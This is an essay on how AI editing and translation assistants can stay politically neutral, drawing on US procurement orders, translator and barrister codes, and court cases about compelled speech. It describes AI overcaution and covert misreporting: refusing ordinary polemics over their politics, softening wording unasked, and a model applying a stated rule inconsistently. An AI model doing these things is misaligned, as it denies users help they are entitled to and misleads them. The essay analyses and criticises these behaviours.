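When the assistant improves style, it often joins sentences, and the joining word can change the claim. "The town loosened its gun laws, and the burglaries stopped" describes two events. "After the town loosened its gun laws, the burglaries stopped" suggests that the first caused the second, and changing "after" to "because" makes that claim explicit. An editor who thinks gun laws prevent crime might prefer "after", and one who thinks they don't might prefer "because", without either noticing why.

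Translating a text or rebuilding an argument involves choices that a traditional word processor doesn't make. A translator has to choose among the political terms of another language. For immigrants without legal status, French has *clandestins* (which suggests people in hiding), *sans-papiers* (which suggests people who lack papers), and the official-sounding *en situation irrégulière*. None of these matches "illegal immigrants" exactly. Similarly, two editors asked to rebuild the same weak argument may choose entirely different evidence.

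The claim that an editing assistant is like a word processor is therefore true for spelling, mostly true for grammar, doubtful for style and translation, and false for rebuilding an argument. One assistant may do all of these in a single conversation. The argument about responsibility also weakens as the assistant does more of the writing. Someone who types a letter in a word processor chooses every word, so the software's maker has little to answer for. When an assistant chooses some of the words, the user is still responsible to readers for the whole letter, but the provider is responsible to the user for the assistant's choices.

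### When every wording takes a side

Sometimes an assistant has to choose between two defensible terms, each associated with one side of a debate. "Illegal immigrant" emphasizes the breach of the law, and its critics object to calling a person illegal. "Undocumented immigrant" makes the problem sound like missing paperwork, which its critics say hides the breach. "Gun control" draws attention to the government's power over owners, while "gun safety" names something that hardly anyone opposes.

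A term halfway between the two may not be neutral either. "Unauthorised immigrant" is less harsh than "illegal" and less sympathetic than "undocumented", but it still expresses a moderate position. Fisher and colleagues argue that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, because the views between left and right are also political. An assistant that changed both writers' terms to "unauthorised" would treat them equally, but it would replace the description each had chosen.

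Plainer terms sometimes exist. Both gun letters are about "gun laws", a term most people on either side could accept, and an assistant could sensibly use it when answering a question in its own voice. But if a supporter wrote "gun safety" in a polemic to make opposition sound unreasonable, changing it to "gun laws" removes part of the argument.

When the user supplies the text, the assistant can avoid most of these choices by keeping the writer's own term, whether "illegal" or "undocumented", so it doesn't need to find a neutral one. This rule isn't enough when the assistant has to choose a word itself, as when the user asks for a headline or has used both terms in the same draft. It then usually makes sense to use the term that fits the rest of the text, and if the text doesn't show which term fits, the assistant can ask.

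Summaries for other readers are harder, because the assistant speaks in its own voice. It could put the writer's word in quotation marks, but quotation marks around "illegal" can look like a sneer. Attributing the word to the writer, as in "whom the writer calls illegal immigrants", also creates some distance, but less. The assistant should use the same method for "undocumented".

### Neutral in fact or neutral by policy

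A provider's policy of running the assistant as if it were a neutral tool can be good even if the assistant is not actually a neutral tool. Similarly, a driving examiner may think that teenagers shouldn't be on the road at all and still mark every candidate against the same list of faults. People can want the marking done that way without believing that the examiner has no opinions.

The policy needs another justification, since "it's only software" can no longer justify it. The autonomy argument provides one, because both letter-writers have the same claim to say what they mean. A company that no longer assumes its model is neutral by nature, but wants it to behave neutrally, also has to measure which way the model's edits lean and correct them.

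A policy of serving all viewpoints can also have exceptions. A word processor will print a death threat, so a provider that took the comparison literally would have to let its assistant help improve one. Because a threat isn't a viewpoint, a provider that has only adopted the policy can refuse without contradicting itself.

The policy isn't neutral between every moral outlook, as critics may object. Fisher and colleagues point out that the idea of political neutrality already favours values such as tolerance and civility. Somebody who thinks that opponents of gun control deserve no hearing will regard equal help as a concession to them. But the policy only has to treat the two letters even-handedly, and people who disagree about guns can check whether it does.

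### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues conclude that true political neutrality in AI is impossible, but they quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight techniques for getting closer to neutrality. Four apply to single outputs, three to an AI system as a whole, and one to all the systems in use. The techniques were meant for answers to political questions, and several work quite differently in editing.

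| Technique | What it would mean for the gun letters | Does it suit editing? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline both letters | No. It is even-handed but helps nobody |
| Avoidance | Return general information about gun laws | No. Neither writer gets a letter |
| Reasonable pluralism | Add the other side's case | Only if the writer asks |
| Output transparency | Say where an edit may have changed the slant | Yes, alongside marked changes |
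| Uniform neutrality | Follow the same rules whoever is writing | Yes |
| Reflective neutrality | Follow the writer's own leaning | Yes, if the text shows that leaning |
| System transparency | Publish which way the assistant's edits tend to lean | Yes |
| Neutrality through diversity | Rely on competing assistants with different leanings | Only as a fallback |

The effect of reasonable pluralism, which means presenting all the reasonable views on a question, changes most between answering questions and editing a user's writing. When Fisher and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for political opinions, 99.3% of its answers took this form. That is good when a model answers questions, but a model that edited the same way would add a counterargument to almost every polemic.

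Uniform and reflective neutrality normally conflict. A uniform system gives everyone the same answer, which Fisher and colleagues think limits users' control. A reflective system mirrors each user's bias, which they think is less fair and could reinforce that bias. The conflict mostly disappears in editing, because an assistant can apply the same rule, "keep the writer's position", to everyone and still reflect each writer's view. Under that rule, an edited letter about gun control supports or opposes it according to the writer's draft.

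The assistant should take the position it helps to argue from the draft, not from what it remembers about the user. A student who supports gun control may have to argue against it in a school debate. An assistant that nudged her speech towards her usual opinions would spoil it, even though it would be reflecting her views.

Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" for a whole system, which would break down a model's leanings by type and report their likely sources. For an editing tool, a useful label would cover edits as well as opinions, since the two can lean in opposite directions. The researchers warn that disclosure doesn't remove a bias, and that people can be influenced even by a bias they know about. Relying on competition between assistants has the same limits. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most models leaned liberal, and a writer can't choose an assistant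 by its leaning unless somebody has published it.

### The American government's version

The US government applies a version of the neutral-tool view to the AI it buys. Under Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles. The models must be truthful when asked for facts or analysis, and they "shall be neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

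An order that models *shall* be neutral tools sets a policy for them rather than describing them, since it assumes they might not be neutral. One complaint behind it is unequal access. According to the order, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but accepted the same request for people of other races.

The order also has an exception that matters for editing. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user has prompted those judgments or can easily find out about them. A federal employee who pastes in a one-sided speech and asks for a stronger ending has prompted the partisan judgment, so the model may write it. The exception permits this help but doesn't require it. The ban also doesn't cover a political lean that nobody intended, which may be the most common kind in editing. The truthfulness requirement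 shouldn't interfere with the speech, since a request to improve a text isn't normally a request for facts.

In December 2025 the White House budget director told agencies how to apply the order. His memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), keeps the exception but drops the words "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

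Vendors must supply their acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased outputs. An agency may also ask for test results, such as comparisons of paired prompts on political subjects, but it doesn't have to, so it could buy an editing tool without seeing how the tool treats letters arguing opposite sides of an issue. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

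The order creates no right that a private person could enforce against the government, so someone correcting a letter at home can't invoke it if an assistant refuses to help. It binds federal agencies and, through their contracts, the companies that sell to them. It exempts some national security systems, and the memo also leaves out models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences.

### What changed in 2026

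The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, went further in a draft contract clause in March 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The clause repeated the ban on partisan judgments but left out the exception for judgments the user has prompted. It also barred an AI system from refusing work because of its vendor's "discretionary policies". The law firm Baker Botts, in *GSA's New AI Clause*, ranked this override of vendors' safety policies among the clause's most important effects.

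Under these rules, if an official asked for a more partisan speech, a vendor that refused because of company policy would break the clause, but it might fear that writing the speech would break it too. The better reading is that a vendor does not encode partisanship when the user asks for it. The missing exception would have made that clear.

After GSA revised the draft in June, technology companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections, some of them to the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns*). The version that took effect on 19 October mostly drops that term and the ban on partisan judgments, according to Will's later article, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and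 objectively. The clause expressly covers AI tools for working on documents, so it applies to much of the editing that government staff do.

The March draft gave the government the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and GSA kept that right. A partisan ending that a user asked for would not count as unsolicited, but an unrequested disclaimer about gun violence or a sentence softened without the user's knowledge might.

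The order and the budget office's memo still apply alongside the new clause. On 20 October the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials template contract language based on the order and the memo, and reminded them that compliance is mandatory, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

### Whether a demand for neutrality is pressure on speech

Critics of the order think it threatens the freedom it is supposed to protect. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) points out that the government is the technology industry's biggest customer, so companies must now weigh content decisions against the administration's wishes. Fisher and colleagues add that the First Amendment protects companies as well as individuals, and that government limits on how companies moderate speech may violate it.

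The order's examples strengthen the criticism. The only dogma it names is DEI, in which it includes the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation (2025) warned that AI tools bought by the government may suppress references to systemic racism and racial disparities. If an official asks for grammar corrections to a report that blames systemic racism for unequal prison sentences, the exception for user-prompted judgments should protect the phrase "systemic racism", but a vendor worried about its contract might prefer a model that replaces it with a vaguer one.

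The government replies that it is only choosing what to buy. The order states that the federal government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in ...". This answer is reasonable, though incomplete. An agency that buys translation software can insist on faithful translations, and few people would call that censorship of the software company.

The reply is weaker when a company sells the same model to the government and the public, because a change made for one customer may reach all of them. Vendors can limit this by giving government users separate instructions, which the budget office's memo recognises as a way to control a model. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor has failed to comply, the order makes the vendor pay to remove the model, which gives vendors a reason to avoid anything an official might call ideological. GSA's October clause reduces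 the risk by capping removal costs at 25% of the affected order.

Much of the remaining pressure comes from the vague word "ideological", which neither the order nor the memo defines. For editing tools, an agency could avoid the word and require the assistant to leave a user's position and terms alone unless asked to change them. It could test this with texts from opposing sides, including both "systemic racism" and "reverse discrimination". A vendor could then check whether its product complied without guessing what the current administration considers a dogma.

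## How printers, translators, editors and barristers treat work they disagree with

Many translators and editors serve clients they disagree with because they see it as part of the job. The argument from professional role applies the same idea to AI assistants, which may have leanings, as any barrister does, but should still correct the writing in letters both for and against gun control.

"I was only doing my job" is generally a poor excuse, so professionals who help with work they disagree with need a better justification. They have one if the public benefits from everyone having access to the service, people can find out the rules beforehand, and the client answers for the content. Getaway drivers fail the first condition because the public doesn't benefit from equal access to them. Secret rules fail the second because a client can't tell a professional refusal from a personal one. If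 a user wants forty versions of a letter to send under invented names, the third condition fails because readers can't hold anyone responsible for the content. An ordinary letter to a newspaper meets the conditions much better, because its writer signs it and some AI providers publish their rules.

### Franklin's press and Franklin's newspaper

In 1731 Benjamin Franklin printed a handbill for a ship about to sail to Barbados. It ended with a warning that "No Sea Hens nor Black Gowns" (meaning clergy) could come aboard. Some customers were so offended that they gave up his newspaper. Franklin replied that year with his *Apology for Printers*, in which he mostly defended himself.

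Franklin wrote that a smith or a shoemaker can work for people of every persuasion without offending anyone, but that most of what a printer prints promotes one opinion or opposes another. He said printers "chearfully serve all contending Writers that pay them well" because they believe that both sides deserve a hearing and that truth will win if both get one. He thought it unreasonable to assume that printers approve of what they print, since they print so many contradictory things. He also argued that if they all printed only what they approved of, people would have nothing to read but printers' opinions.

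That last argument works even for someone who doubts that truth usually wins. But it depends on all printers behaving alike, since readers would lose little if only one printer had scruples. AI companies are closer to the case Franklin feared, because there are only a few large ones and each company's rule covers all of its users.

Franklin also turned down a lot of work. He refused to print anything that might encourage immorality or do "real Injury to any Person", however much the customer offered, and he angered large groups by refusing their attacks on rival parties and individuals. The ban on injury would suit an assistant well and would rule out a pamphlet calling for the expulsion of a minority. The other two rules are riskier to copy. The printer decides what counts as immoral, and a ban on party attacks could exclude both gun letters, since each tells its opponents to be ashamed.

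He admitted that he should probably have refused the handbill as well. He had never seen the term "sea hens" before and hadn't asked what it meant. An AI assistant is likely to know more slang, but it often knows just as little about the dispute behind a text that a user pastes in.

In his autobiography, Franklin described a stricter policy for his newspaper. When he refused to publish personal attacks, the writers told him that a newspaper was like a stagecoach, with a seat for anyone who paid. He answered that he would print the piece separately if they liked, but he had promised his subscribers something useful or entertaining and couldn't fill their papers with private quarrels.

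The word "editor" covers two jobs. A newspaper's editor chooses what its readers see, and may reject a letter because it is abusive, dull or one of too many on the same subject. A copy-editor works on a text for its author or publisher. Freelance copy-editors are generally free to turn down a manuscript, even over its politics, but one who takes the job is supposed to help the author make the author's own case. An AI assistant correcting a letter to a newspaper is doing a copy-editor's work. The newspaper's editor can still reject the letter, and knows the paper's readers. A provider that declines to help with the letter to protect those readers is making a decision that belongs to the newspaper's editor, who is better placed to make it.

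### What translators owe a text

The Fédération internationale des traducteurs set out principles for translators worldwide in *La Charte du traducteur* (1963, amended 1994). A translation must "render exactly the idea and form of the original", but it need not be literal, because a translator may have to adapt a text to convey its atmosphere in another language. The American Translators Association's *Code of Ethics Commentary* (2020) is more specific about tone, stating that a faithful translation has the same emotional impact as the original, with nothing added or left out. By that standard, the line about the grieving widow must be as harsh in French as in the original, and a politer version from a model would be a bad translation.

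Under the charter, translators must refuse to give a text an *interpretation* they don't approve of, which protects them from clients who want the meaning changed. If a supporter of gun control asks for a French version of an opponent's letter that makes its writer sound unhinged, the translator should refuse, whatever they think about guns. This article is easy to misread as permission to refuse texts the translator disagrees with. The charter also tells translators to avoid subjects beyond their competence and to avoid working under humiliating conditions, but it doesn't list disagreement with the author as a reason to decline. In practice, a freelance translator can turn down a job without giving any reason.

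An older code from the American Translators Association (1988) required translators to decline assignments they believed to be for illegal or dishonest purposes, or against the public interest. Two translators with opposite politics could usually agree about what is illegal or dishonest. "Against the public interest" is much looser, and a supporter of gun control could sincerely apply it to a letter opposing gun control. A provider that borrowed this rule would do better to leave that phrase out.

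Except in emergencies, members of the International Association of Conference Translators who withdraw from a contract they have accepted must give reasonable notice and a valid reason, and propose a competent substitute. This is a useful standard for long documents. If an AI assistant translates eight chapters of a political memoir and stops at the ninth, the author may need a different translator, with a different style, for the rest. The assistant should at least explain why it stopped and hand over everything it has finished.

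Some scholars think these codes rest on a false picture of translation. Mona Baker argued in *Translation and Conflict* (2006) that translators always take part in the conflicts they translate. They help circulate one account of events or another, and their choice of labels, notes and prefaces affects how readers understand it. For Baker, every assignment therefore involves an ethical choice about whether to reproduce the text's views or keep a distance from them, if necessary by refusing the work. Lambert's *How ethical are codes of ethics?* (2018) describes the codes as using illusions of neutrality to sell translations. A similar criticism could be made of Franklin, who was paid five shillings to print the handbill.

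Baker is right that translators take part in disputes, and the choice between *clandestins* and *sans-papiers* is a small example. But a translator can take part by conveying one side's case faithfully, and then do the same for the other side. Baker's argument is a reason for translators to think about their choices and be open about them. It is a reason to refuse a text only when spreading it would be wrong, which is again a question of complicity.

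### The cab-rank rule

English barristers follow the cab-rank rule, which compares them to the taxi driver at the front of the queue, who has to take the next passenger. Franklin had rejected a similar comparison for his newspaper. *The BSB Handbook* requires self-employed barristers to accept a suitable case from a professional client, usually a solicitor, whatever they think of the character, cause or guilt of the person they would represent. The Bar Standards Board (2023) explained that the rule exists so that everyone can get legal advice.

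The rule has many exceptions. Barristers may refuse a case if it clashes with an existing commitment, if nobody has offered a proper fee, or if the work is abroad. They *must* refuse if they aren't competent to handle it or if the instructions would require them to break the law.

A separate rule in the handbook is a better model for an assistant. It forbids barristers to withhold their services because the case or the client's opinions are objectionable to them "or to any section of the public". This rule lacks the long list of exceptions because it only removes one reason for refusing a case and doesn't oblige anybody to take one. According to the official guidance, which the Legal Services Board reprinted in *Reflections on the cab rank rules* (2023), such refusals are inconsistent with a barrister's role in upholding access to justice. An assistant under a similar rule could still decline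 to help with a letter because it couldn't read the handwriting or the service was overloaded, but not because the provider or its critics disliked the letter's politics.

The analogy with a trial is weaker. A judge hears both sides, but a newspaper that prints a letter against gun control may never print a reply. The stakes also differ, since a badly defended client may go to prison. On the other hand, the cab-rank rule can make a barrister spend months on a cause they detest. Nobody at an AI company has to do anything like that when an AI corrects a letter, so a much weaker public interest is enough to justify the help.

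The rule's exception for foreign work matters for a service with users in many countries. Counsel's *The cab rank rule ethical choices* explains that if barristers had to accept foreign cases, a state without the rule of law could make them help oppress its citizens. Barristers may therefore use their own moral judgment about work abroad. An assistant could face a similar problem if a ministry that jails its critics asked for help denouncing them, while the critics were too frightened to ask for help replying. A provider could reasonably refuse because the ministry punishes people who answer back, and the same reason would apply to a government of any political colour.

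The cab-rank rule also doesn't cover members of the public who hire a barrister directly, the clients most like an assistant's users. Legal Futures' *"Complete backing" for not extending cab-rank rule to public access work* reports that everyone who responded to a Bar Standards Board consultation on this agreed that extending the rule might make barristers give up such work. That practical worry doesn't transfer to AI assistants, because a company with a billion users is unlikely to close its service over having to correct letters from both sides.

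Enforcement is the cab-rank rule's main weakness. In 2023 some barristers signed a Declaration of Conscience, pledging not to prosecute climate protesters or work on fossil fuel projects. Several reported themselves to the regulator, which decided to take no action unless they refused a case. The Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulators, observed that barristers can easily avoid unwanted clients by citing one of the rule's exceptions, according to Legal Futures' *"Relatively straightforward" for barristers to avoid cab-rank rule*. A rejected client can't inspect the barrister's diary, and the Board thought that regulators had rarely, if ever, enforced the rule. The barristers' representative body found it "hard to fathom" why the Board would oppose a rule that supports consumer choice, according to Legal Futures' *Bar Council*.

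A model's stated reason for refusing a request can be as unreliable as a barrister's claim to be too busy for a case. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to criticise President Erdoğan, it cited a rule about all political figures that it didn't apply to Donald Trump. But a tester can check a model for this kind of inconsistency by sending it the same request about a hundred politicians, and a client can't test a barrister that way.

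American lawyers have more freedom to choose their clients. Under Model Rule 1.2(b), which the American Bar Association reprints in *50 States Adoption of MRPC 1.2c*, taking on a client "does not constitute an endorsement" of the client's views or activities, political or otherwise. Another part of Rule 1.2 forbids lawyers to help with conduct they know is criminal or fraudulent. The official comment to Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.2 Scope of Representation* adds that people with controversial causes should be able to get a lawyer.

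A provider could likewise say that it doesn't endorse what its assistant helps people write, but people would believe this only if they could see the assistant helping opposing sides, as Franklin's customers could see him do.

The State Bar of Arizona, in *ER 1.2 Scope of Representation*, warns that a lawyer may have a conflict of interest if their political views might limit their willingness or ability to represent someone well. A lawyer can notice this and withdraw, but a model may soften a letter without anything in its reply to indicate a problem. The provider therefore has to look for the equivalent conflict by testing how the model edits writing from both sides of an issue.

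### Refusing a message and refusing a person

Two supreme courts have considered businesses that declined to produce a message. One was the UK Supreme Court, in *Lee v Ashers Baking Company Ltd and others* (2018). Mr Lee, a gay man in Belfast, had ordered a cake with a picture of Bert and Ernie and the slogan "Support Gay Marriage". The bakery's Christian owners accepted the order, then cancelled it and refunded him. He got a similar cake elsewhere in time for his party. A county court awarded him £500 for discrimination, and he won again on appeal, but the Supreme Court unanimously found for the bakery.

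Lady Hale, who gave the judgment, concluded that the owners had objected "to the message, not the messenger". They would have sold Lee a cake without the slogan and would have refused the slogan to a heterosexual customer. Supporting gay marriage was also not a proxy for being gay, because people of every sexual orientation support it.

The county court judge had compared Lee with an imaginary customer who wanted a cake supporting heterosexual marriage. The bakery's lawyer objected that the law requires comparing people, not messages. Changing the customer while keeping the message the same shows whether a business turns away certain people. Testing whether it turns away certain opinions requires changing the message and keeping the customer the same, as the gun letters do. An assistant could therefore treat every customer alike, in the sense that mattered to Lady Hale, and still completely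 fail to provide equal access.

Northern Ireland also forbids discrimination over political opinion, and on this Lady Hale was less sure. Lee held the opinion he wanted on the cake, so one could argue that refusing the message amounted to refusing him. She relied instead on the owners' own freedom of belief and expression. The bakery could not lawfully have refused to sell Lee cakes because he supported gay marriage, but it did not have to make a product expressing a view its owners deeply rejected. This was so whether or not anyone would have taken the slogan as the bakery's opinion.

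The message of an opinionated letter is nearly always this closely tied to the person who brings it, apart from cases like a student assigned one side of a debate. But the distinction between them matters in practice when an assistant remembers earlier conversations. An assistant that declined the anti-control letter from everyone would be refusing a message, but if it remembered who had brought the letter and put less effort into that user's job application a week later, it would be penalising a person. Even someone who fully accepts the Ashers judgment should object to that.

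In the American case, Lorie Smith, a website designer in Colorado, wanted to start making wedding websites, but not for same-sex weddings. She sued before the state could act against her, and no customer was involved. The US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make her create sites for same-sex weddings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). The ruling depended heavily on facts both sides had agreed in advance, including that she would work with clients of any sexual orientation and that the sites would express her ideas as well as the couple's. Each site would also be original work displaying her company's name, according to WashU's *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis*.

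Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, thought the law regulated the refusal of a service, not speech. Smith could put biblical quotations about marriage on every site she made, as long as she sold those sites to everyone. Otherwise, Sotomayor warned, a shop could define its product as "passport photos for white people" and claim it was only choosing what to express.

The Court's majority included speechwriters among the people whom government can't force to say what they don't believe, but that doesn't settle whether a letter edited by an AI assistant is the *provider's* speech. A spelling correction looks like an ordinary product, the same for every customer, while a new closing line is closer to custom work. The Court acknowledged that deciding which businesses are expressive could be difficult, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Court left unclear whether a strong enough public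 interest could ever justify compelling such businesses to speak.

The limits of the British ruling are also unclear, because Lady Hale did not restrict the right to political or religious messages, as Rowbottom (2018) points out in *Cakes, Gay Marriage and the Right against Compelled Speech*. Courts already compel some speech. For example, they can order a newspaper that loses a defamation case to publish a summary of the judgment, even if its editor disagrees with it.

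Both courts decided what the state may force a business to do. Neither had to decide whether the baker or the designer *should* have refused. A provider with the same legal freedom still needs a reason to refuse one of the letter-writers.

### Where an assistant differs from all of them

A translator who declines to translate a letter against gun control can pass it to a willing colleague, but an AI assistant has no such colleague because the same policy governs all its conversations. It can suggest another service, which is adequate for a spelling check but much less so for a long translation.

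The same scale makes accepting the wrong text more serious. A printer who misjudged a leaflet made one mistake, but a provider whose rules allowed incitement would repeat the mistake for everyone who asked. So a provider has more reason than Franklin did both to serve all opinions and to be strict about real injury.

Professionals also usually know more about the job than an AI assistant does. A solicitor has normally spoken to the client before a barrister sees the case, and Franklin could have asked the ship's captain what a sea hen was. An assistant may have only the pasted text, but missing context is a poor reason to suspect an ordinary polemic. The assistant can ask a question when the answer would change what it should do. Because it can't check the answer, its rules should depend as much as possible on what is in the text and what the user wants done to it.

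A barrister who breaks the bar's rules answers to a regulator. An AI company mostly writes its own rules for editing, interprets them and decides whether its model has followed them. It can also change them overnight for all its users. A provider that wants the trust people give to a profession would have to publish its rules, announce changes to them, and let outsiders test its assistant with letters that argue opposite sides of an issue.

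## Limits that do not depend on agreement: violence, hatred, falsehood and targeting

Franklin printed for all sides but refused anything that would do a person real injury. An AI provider can set similar limits, but it needs a way to tell whether a limit concerns injury or just blocks opinions the provider dislikes.

### The reversal check

One way to check whether a rule depends on agreement is to reverse the viewpoint of a text it blocks. The provider writes the rule down without naming a side, then rewrites the text to serve the other side, keeping whatever the rule prohibits. If the rule blocks the original but allows the rewrite, it depends on agreement, however neutral its wording.

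The letter for gun control included the home address of the shopkeeper who sells rifles. In the reversed version, an opponent of gun control publishes the address of a woman who runs a petition for stricter laws. A rule against exposing people to intimidation applies to both. A rule against "endangering public safety" might also apply to both, but a supporter of gun control could use it against any letter that asks for looser laws.

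Choosing the reversal is the hard part. A pamphlet that calls for expelling a religious minority should be compared with one that calls for expelling some other group, preferably one the first pamphlet's author belongs to. A pamphlet defending the minority might seem to be the opposite, but it threatens nobody, so a rule against threats should allow it.

Some rules that look neutral favour one side of a debate. A rule against texts that urge violence, for example, would block an op-ed in favour of sending troops to defend an ally but allow one against it. It would also block arguments for the death penalty. A narrower rule against urging *readers* to attack people would allow all of these texts.

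A rule can pass the check and still be a bad one, as a ban on all letters about guns would be.

### Five texts

The check is easier to judge on particular cases:

- A leaflet tells readers to go to a gun dealer's house on Saturday and beat him up. Reversed, the victim is the woman with the petition.
- A pamphlet calls a religious minority vermin. Reversed, it says the same of the majority.
- An op-ed for gun control claims that gun deaths in the county doubled last year, when the official count rose from 50 to 60. Reversed, an opponent makes the same mistake about burglaries.
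- A letter to elderly widows tries to frighten them into thinking that burglars will pick them first if gun control passes. Reversed, it tells them they will be shot on their own doorsteps if it fails.
- An essay calls a religion's doctrine of hell cruel and its scripture incoherent. Reversed, a believer attacks atheism just as harshly.

| Text | Edit? | Translate? | Summarise? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
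| Call to violence | No | Not for the sender; yes for the victim, the police or a moderator | Yes, with the threat stated plainly | It asks readers to attack someone |
| Dehumanising pamphlet | Spelling at most | Usually, at full harshness | Yes, as the author's claims | It degrades people instead of arguing about a policy |
| Op-ed with a false statistic | Yes, flagging the figure separately | Yes, keeping the figure and flagging it | Yes, attributing the figure and flagging it | The error can mislead people whichever side it helps |
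| Letter playing on a group's fears | Correct it, but don't sharpen the appeal to fear | Yes | Yes, including whom it is aimed at | It tries to frighten people out of weighing the question |
| Attack on religious doctrine | Yes, including making it stronger | Yes, at full harshness | Yes | It attacks beliefs, which believers can defend |

None of these answers changes when the text is reversed.

The leaflet about the gun dealer names a victim and a day, so even correcting its spelling would be help with a planned assault. A summary of a threat is different because its reader may be the person in danger. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which twelve safety experts at Apple used a tool for writing rules about model behaviour. The problems they worked on included summaries that repeated hurtful names and models that blocked physical threats a user needed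 to monitor. An assistant can usually solve both by leaving out the slur and keeping the threat. "He insults you and says he will come to your house on Saturday" is a good summary, while "The sender is upset" omits the threat and could get someone hurt.

The pamphlet's author may also have an opinion about policy, and the assistant should help express it. A letter arguing that the country should admit half as many immigrants is an ordinary polemic. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for all the reasons for putting Christians into camps, and the model refuses but offers to discuss concerns about religion's role in public life. Christians are the largest religious group in the United States, so the example suggests that the rule doesn't protect only minorities.

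In the essay on religion, it is hard to tell an attack on a doctrine from an attack on its believers. "This doctrine is cruel" is clearly about the doctrine, while "Anyone who believes it is a fool" insults believers, though no more than the gun letters insult voters. A provider would do better to treat ordinary insults as polemic and restrict only language that denies people's humanity. If it does protect believers from insults, it should protect atheists too. A tester could adapt the essay to several religions and check whether the assistant softens "cruel" to "challenging" for only some of them.

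### How much targeting matters

Campaigners often write to particular groups, and pensioners may want to read a letter about pensions. The letter to the widows is worse because its author chose them for being afraid. If targeting a group made a message far more powerful, a provider might have reason to refuse even to correct it.

The evidence on AI persuasion suggests otherwise, though only indirectly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people tried to change British participants' opinions on policy in live text conversations. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. That lead seems to come mainly from how much information the models can supply. When a model was held to human message lengths and typing speeds, it did no better than debaters who had received extra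 coaching.

The lead was also fairly even across audiences. It was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. Of 14 characteristics, only people's initial opinion and how much they knew about the issue reliably changed its size; demographic characteristics did not.

The experiment didn't compare targeted messages with untargeted ones, and a model in conversation, unlike a printed letter, can adapt to each reply. Still, if most of a message's persuasive power comes from facts and arguments that work on nearly everyone, targeting a demographic group probably adds less danger than the general persuasive writing that providers already allow.

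The remaining objection is that the letter is manipulative. It is meant to scare the widows, and people outside the group may never see it or have a chance to answer it. This is a good reason for an AI not to make the letter more frightening, but a poor reason to refuse to correct its spelling.

### The same leaflet for an author, a moderator and a historian

Suppose three people ask an AI to translate the same German leaflet, which calls a minority vermin, into English. The first wrote it and wants to hand it out in Leeds. The second moderates an online forum and has to decide whether to delete it. The third is studying the movement that printed it.

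All three need the same English translation. If the assistant softened "vermin" to "unwelcome guests", the moderator might leave the leaflet up and the historian might misjudge the movement. The reason someone wants the leaflet translated can affect whether the assistant should translate it, but it shouldn't affect how harsh the translation is.

The leaflet doesn't show who is asking. The request sometimes does, as when a user writes "our flyer" or the text arrives through a company's moderation software. But anyone can claim to be a historian, and asking users their purpose would mostly catch those who answer honestly.

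The assistant therefore needs a rule for each kind of request. If 100 people asked for a translation of such a leaflet, perhaps 85 would be moderators, researchers or members of the minority, and 15 would be propagandists. These numbers are invented, but the balance seems plausible. Declining would only inconvenience them, since they could all use free translation software, and most of them would have good reasons for asking. Among people asking for a more rousing version, the proportions would probably be reversed. So the sensible default is to decline to strengthen the leaflet but to translate it unless the request shows that the user means to distribute it.

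The assistant can also choose a format that suits legitimate uses, such as a line-by-line translation with notes on slurs and coded phrases. This is more useful to the moderator and the historian than a translation without notes. The notes don't help the propagandist, who can still delete them.

Translating a call to violence for its sender could help to get someone beaten, but the person asking may be the intended victim, who has received a message they can't read. An assistant that doesn't know which of them is asking should translate it, because the victim may have no time to look for a translation elsewhere.

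### Correcting a false figure

Falsehood comes up far more often than incitement, and it seems easier to handle neutrally because a figure is either right or wrong. If a writer asks for a proofread of an op-ed that says gun deaths doubled, and the assistant knows they rose by a fifth, it can correct the figure silently, leave it without comment, or leave it and tell the writer it is wrong.

Silently correcting a factual error goes beyond a request to proofread. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) distinguishes proofreading, which deals with grammar, from revising, which deals with facts, though it notes that people sometimes use "proofreading" for both. If an AI silently changes "doubled" to "rose by 20%", a writer who asked only for grammar fixes could publish the new figure above an argument that still depends on the old one.

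The assistant may also be wrong about whether a figure is false. "Gun deaths" can include or exclude suicides, so a figure that is false under one definition may be true under the other. *CLFEC* (2026), a project on correcting professional writing in Chinese, instructs its model to fix factual errors, including statistics, but to leave the text alone if it is ambiguous or if a correction would distort its meaning. Correcting a figure in a polemic would often distort the meaning, because the disputed figure is often the main point.

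Leaving the false figure in place without comment is faithful to the text but doesn't help the writer much. An opponent will look the number up, and readers who don't will believe something false. The assistant may have no choice when its output goes straight into another program. In a conversation, it can easily add a note below the corrected text: "The county's own count rose from 50 to 60, which is not double. I have left your sentence as it is."

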